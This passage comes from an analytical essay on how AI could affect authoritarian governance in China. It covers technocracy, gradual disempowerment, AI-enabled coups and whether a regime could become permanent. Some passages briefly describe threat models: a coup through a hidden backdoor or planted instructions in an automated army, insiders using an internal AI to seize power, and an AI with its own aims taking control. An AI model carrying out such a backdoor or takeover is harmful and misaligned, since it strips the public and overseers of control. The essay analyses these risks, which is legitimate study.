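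Bell acknowledges that leaders in a meritocracy may abuse their power, that the hierarchy may harden, and that people outside it may see no reason to accept it. He has suggested that a referendum could help with the last of these problems. This seems right, but a government that needed a referendum would be admitting that competence wasn't enough. In *技术治理的限度及其转型*, an article on the limits of governing by technology, Peng Bo (2020), a professor of public affairs in Shanghai, calls it a fallacy to think that such government legitimises itself. He also finds that technology helps most with small problems that officials can diagnose and treat, and much less with large-scale prevention, where the bureaucracy was already weak.

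### What Liu Yongmou would allow

Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University in Beijing, has written at length about technocracy, or government by scientific methods and technical experts, and wants to keep a limited form of it. In *数字治理的认知重构与行动导向*, an article on how to think about digital governance, Liu and Tan Taicheng (2023) argue that officials should use technology where it makes government more efficient, but treat it as a tool and not as a source of truth.

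Liu and Tan object to what they call "pseudo-technical governance" (伪技术治理), in which officials use the language of science while pursuing power or private interests. They also warn against taking technical governance too far. The health code, a tool for tracing infections, had several offshoots, including a "civility code" and a "teacher ethics code", which judged people's behaviour. Liu and Tan would accept a civility code that only improved public services, but they think one that went further would expand officials' power.

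Their most useful distinction is between governance and manipulation. Governance, as they describe it, generally deals with people as a group or a statistical population and doesn't try to control each person's behaviour. Changing traffic lights is therefore governance, but sending someone a coupon because of where she was going looks more like manipulation. Much of the early warning that Party officials want would also fail this test, because it picks out individuals.

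Liu and Tan also take an unusual view of resistance. They don't defend the people who forged health codes during the pandemic, but they think governments have to understand and tolerate some of this "counter-governance" (反治理) as well as control it. In their view, it becomes a problem when officials go further than people will put up with. Someone aiming for Lyu Peng's "low-entropy" society might see such resistance only as disorder to remove.

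Liu and Tan conclude that digital governance risks totalitarianism but doesn't inevitably lead to it. They want laws and institutions to limit the power of officials and technical experts. But the Party directs the officials, the lawmakers and the courts, so these limits would depend on the Party restraining itself, which it sometimes does, as in Zhengzhou.

Other Chinese scholars share some of these worries. Zhang Haizhu and Li Zhixin, in *算法治理逻辑预设中的悖论与范式变革*, write that algorithmic government takes politics out of decisions that involve a choice between values, and that its predictions can be self-fulfilling. They want to "re-politicise" it and put it under political control. In China, political control could equally mean more instructions from the Party or the public debate that a reader in a democracy would probably think of.

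### Rulers who need fewer people

Even rulers who care nothing for their subjects have some reason to keep them healthy and educated, because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need has done a lot to make governments serve people, perhaps more than elections have, and that AI could remove that need even if no machine rebels.

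Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that governments historically built schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing armies. In South Korea and Taiwan, they write, autocrats who invested in education helped to bring about democracy two generations later. By contrast, the rulers of "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less reason to listen to everyone else.

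AI would put countries without oil in the same situation. Suppose a government spends 10 billion yuan on clinics, which makes people healthy enough to produce another 50 billion. At a tax rate of 30%, it gets 15 billion back, so even a completely selfish ruler has a reason to build them. Now suppose machines do most of the work, and healthier people add only 10 billion to output. The government gets back 3 billion and loses 7 billion. Taxes on AI companies may have made it much richer than before, and it could easily afford the loss, but it no longer has a financial reason to pay for the clinics.

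The figures are invented and show only that one motive would weaken. Oil states suggest that other motives can be enough. Norway was already a working democracy when it found oil, and it still is. The Gulf monarchies hardly need their citizens' taxes but provide them with generous services, partly because they fear what citizens would do otherwise. In China, personal income tax already brings in less than a tenth of tax revenue, although taxes on companies and sales also depend on people's work and spending.

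If rulers can do without people's money, the fear of revolt matters more, and the argument is stronger here. Every government so far has needed people to enforce its orders, and some of them refuse. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. This didn't save them, because the army went in under other officers. But a ruler who has to worry about such refusals must keep soldiers and their families reasonably content. With an automated force, a ruler would have no soldiers or families to keep content. No government has an automated force that could police a country, so this part of the argument is about the future.

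Redistribution would not necessarily solve the problem. Feng Xiang wanted the state to own the main AI platforms so that the gains would reach everyone. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on state payments lose their economic leverage over the state and give it leverage over them. Loss of leverage would also undermine Di Dongsheng's "distribution according to disruption", in which groups get subsidies because they alarm the ruling class, since a group has nothing left to bargain with once the police can reliably stop it from causing disruption.

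Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise long before the machines are good enough to replace them. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of powerful AI, whether or not the AI arrives.

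Jedlička is right that people react to forecasts about themselves. But Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of his objection, arguing that companies and governments that hold back will lose to those that don't. His reply also works better in some countries than in others, because it relies on unions, movements and parties that can turn alarm into pressure, and the Party prevents these from forming.

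### Fewer accomplices

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that dictators have always needed other people to run the state. AI that obeyed a dictator could take over key functions, which could let the dictator dispense with allies. Someone could also seize power by taking control of a country's automated army, for instance through a hidden backdoor or instructions that an insider had planted.

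This applies outside China too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about AI that companies use internally before release, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's newest system. They gradually start using it to gain power for themselves. This kind of coup would need far fewer conspirators than an ordinary one, so fewer people could expose it.

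| What restrains the people in charge | Elected government | Party-state | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needing people's work | Weaker after automation | Weaker after automation | Weaker after automation |
| Needing people's money | Taxpayers, unless AI profits replace them | Taxpayers, unless AI profits replace them | Customers, unless they are mostly other companies |
| Soldiers and police who might refuse | Until machines replace them | Until machines replace them | Doesn't apply to most companies |
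| Someone who can remove the leader | Voters, legislature, courts | Other Party leaders | Board, shareholders, courts |

The Party-state differs most in the last row. It has fewer independent bodies that could remove a leader, and the public can't remove one either. Other senior Party members should therefore be worried too. A general secretary needs their support today, but would need it less with an obedient AI that drafted policy, watched officials and commanded the police. Kulveit and colleagues write that one attraction of AI for governments is that, if they can control it, it won't build its own power base as officials do.

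A commenter in a LessWrong discussion titled *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who took power this way would have to trust the AI, since few people would be available to keep it in check. A system with aims of its own could then take power. Leaders who concentrate power to stay in command of AI could therefore end up with less control over it.

### Could such a government last forever?

Bad governments have usually ended because their leaders died or fell out with one another, their subjects rose up, or a foreign power defeated them. The worry about permanence is that AI could prevent most of these endings, so that a mistake in the government's aims would never be corrected.

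People have made confident predictions about technology and one-party rule before. In 2000 Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance* (Zeng, 2020) describes how the Arab Spring of the early 2010s strengthened this optimism. Journalists wrote of a "Facebook Revolution" in Egypt, and scholars wrote of "liberating technology". When the new democracies faltered and China's censors proved effective, many scholars came to see the technology as repressive instead.

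*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) belongs to this second period. It includes a story about Avinash, who posts angry messages about corruption and orders smoke bombs for a speech in a park. The authorities come for him before he can give it, telling him that he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy. The prediction has held up fairly well, given Xinjiang's data-driven detentions and the fall in protest that *AI-tocracy* found. But repression doesn't guarantee that a regime will last. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and many more informants, and the state still collapsed. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces had orders and weapons but held back.

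Both sets of predictions overstated the importance of the technology. The police in Leipzig knew that people were angry and where they would gather, but the outcome depended on whether those ordered to shoot would obey and whether Moscow would send troops. AI may be different if it replaces the people who have to obey, which neither the internet nor security cameras did.

Better detection would still help a government greatly. The Ideas Letter quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who describes China as a "sentinel state" that has moved repression "upstream", to the stage before opponents organise. According to the essay, the censors aim less to stop every outcry than to keep outcries from leaving a lasting memory of resistance. ASPI's researchers found chatbots that avoid the word "crackdown" when shown images of Tiananmen, and such chatbots would help the censors do this.

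The surveillance system is less complete than the number of cameras suggests, though. Zeng describes streets with dozens of cameras, installed by different organisations that record in incompatible formats and don't share their recordings. AI could help connect these cameras, and people would then lose the unintended protection that this inefficiency has given them.

The Party has also changed course without losing power. Li argued in his TED talk that it corrects itself, sometimes dramatically, and it did so when it turned from Mao's planned economy to the market. In December 2022, the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions a few weeks after protests in several cities, although the economic damage and the spread of the virus also put pressure on it. But the turn to the market came only after Mao died. Li gave term limits as an example of a rule that the Party had adopted to prevent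 another leader like Mao, but China abolished the limit on the presidency in 2018.

If AI made a government much less likely to be replaced or fundamentally reformed, that would cause most of the harm people fear from a regime that can never fall, even if the government wasn't permanent. A government with a 3% chance each year of being replaced or fundamentally reformed has about a 22% chance of surviving unchanged for 50 years. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.3%, the government would have an 86% chance of surviving 50 years and a 22% chance of surviving 500. Nobody knows the real figures, and they would not stay constant for centuries.

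### How AI could weaken the Party

A government that stops its opponents from organising can still lose the support it depends on. Zeng identifies economic growth, social stability and ideology as the main sources of the Party's legitimacy. He thinks AI's effect on these will matter more than the help it gives the police.

Economic growth is the main reason the government wants AI, but the same technology could put many people out of work. Zeng cites a 2017 forecast by the McKinsey Global Institute that up to 100 million Chinese workers, or 12% of the workforce, might have to change occupation by 2030. The Party has managed large changes in employment before, when farm workers moved to the cities. This time the people displaced would include office workers and intellectuals. Zeng quotes the political scientist Gao Qiqi, who expects them to be harder to "soothe" than peasants and factory workers.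 The government would hasten this problem by promoting AI so heavily.

Such people are also harder to do without, at least for now, because they write the software, run the hospitals and staff the ministries. Widespread unemployment among them would come when AI was good enough to take many of their jobs but not good enough to run the state. Jedlička's point about conflict seems most relevant to China at this stage, because unemployed graduates could become a political problem well before the government could safely ignore them.

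Private companies build most of the Party's AI, which might also seem to make the Party vulnerable, though Zeng gives this idea only limited support. He writes that companies and local governments carry out the national AI plans according to their own interests, and that people overestimate Beijing's ability to coordinate them. But he also says that the big internet companies cooperate fully with the state. Most have Party committees, and refusing the government would do them too much harm. Hu Dengfeng and two co-authors are more worried, writing in *人工智能时代政府适应性治理研究* (2025) that the growth of algorithmic power and data monopolies is changing who holds authority in government and could produce a "technological Leviathan". The Party can certainly punish a company, but it would have more trouble replacing one whose models it used in every ministry.

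Zeng thinks AI may help the Party ideologically. In 2017 Richard Liu, founder of the online retailer JD.com, said that robots could bring about communism within a generation, after which China would need only one e-commerce company. Zeng considers this future remote, but he thinks that just talking about it benefits the Party, because central planning and communism sound less outdated when people connect them with new technology.

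### Are open societies at a disadvantage?

Nathan Gardels, the editor of the Berggruen Institute's magazine *Noema*, sees an advantage in the same concentration of power. Gardels (2026) writes in *Why China Will Rule AI* that in the West, scientists and popes issue warnings without effect, legislators are slow, and people suspect that companies asking for regulation want to keep out competitors. He argues that no Western institution has the authority to impose control, while in China the Party does, and power there is "nearly impossible ever to lose".

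The first half of this fairly describes how hard it is for democracies to act together, but the second half is less convincing. Gardels expects the Party to thwart any threat to its dominance from superintelligent machines, but he relies heavily on Chen Yixin's list of AI risks, which leaves out machines that escape control. A party that is very good at defeating human rivals may still fail to notice that its own software has become a threat to its power. If that power really is almost impossible to lose, the Chinese public would have no way to replace leaders who handled AI badly.

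The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more cautious about what either country would gain. Its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, but argues that building it would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to turn AGI into wealth, military strength or influence at a reasonable cost compared with other methods, and sometimes this might not work. The report also includes large-scale loss of control and "downstream political effects" among the ways AGI could change the balance of power, so a country could build it first and end up weaker.

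Gardels and CNAS disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Gardels asks who can control AI at home and CNAS asks who would gain from it abroad. CNAS describes its method as "informed speculation", and Gardels has no firmer evidence for his prediction. But CNAS does correct the assumption in his title that authority over AI developers would let China "rule AI". It describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mixture that is still developing, and thinks AGI may never become the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley. It also advises Washington to prepare programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, a problem that Zeng expects to trouble the Party too.
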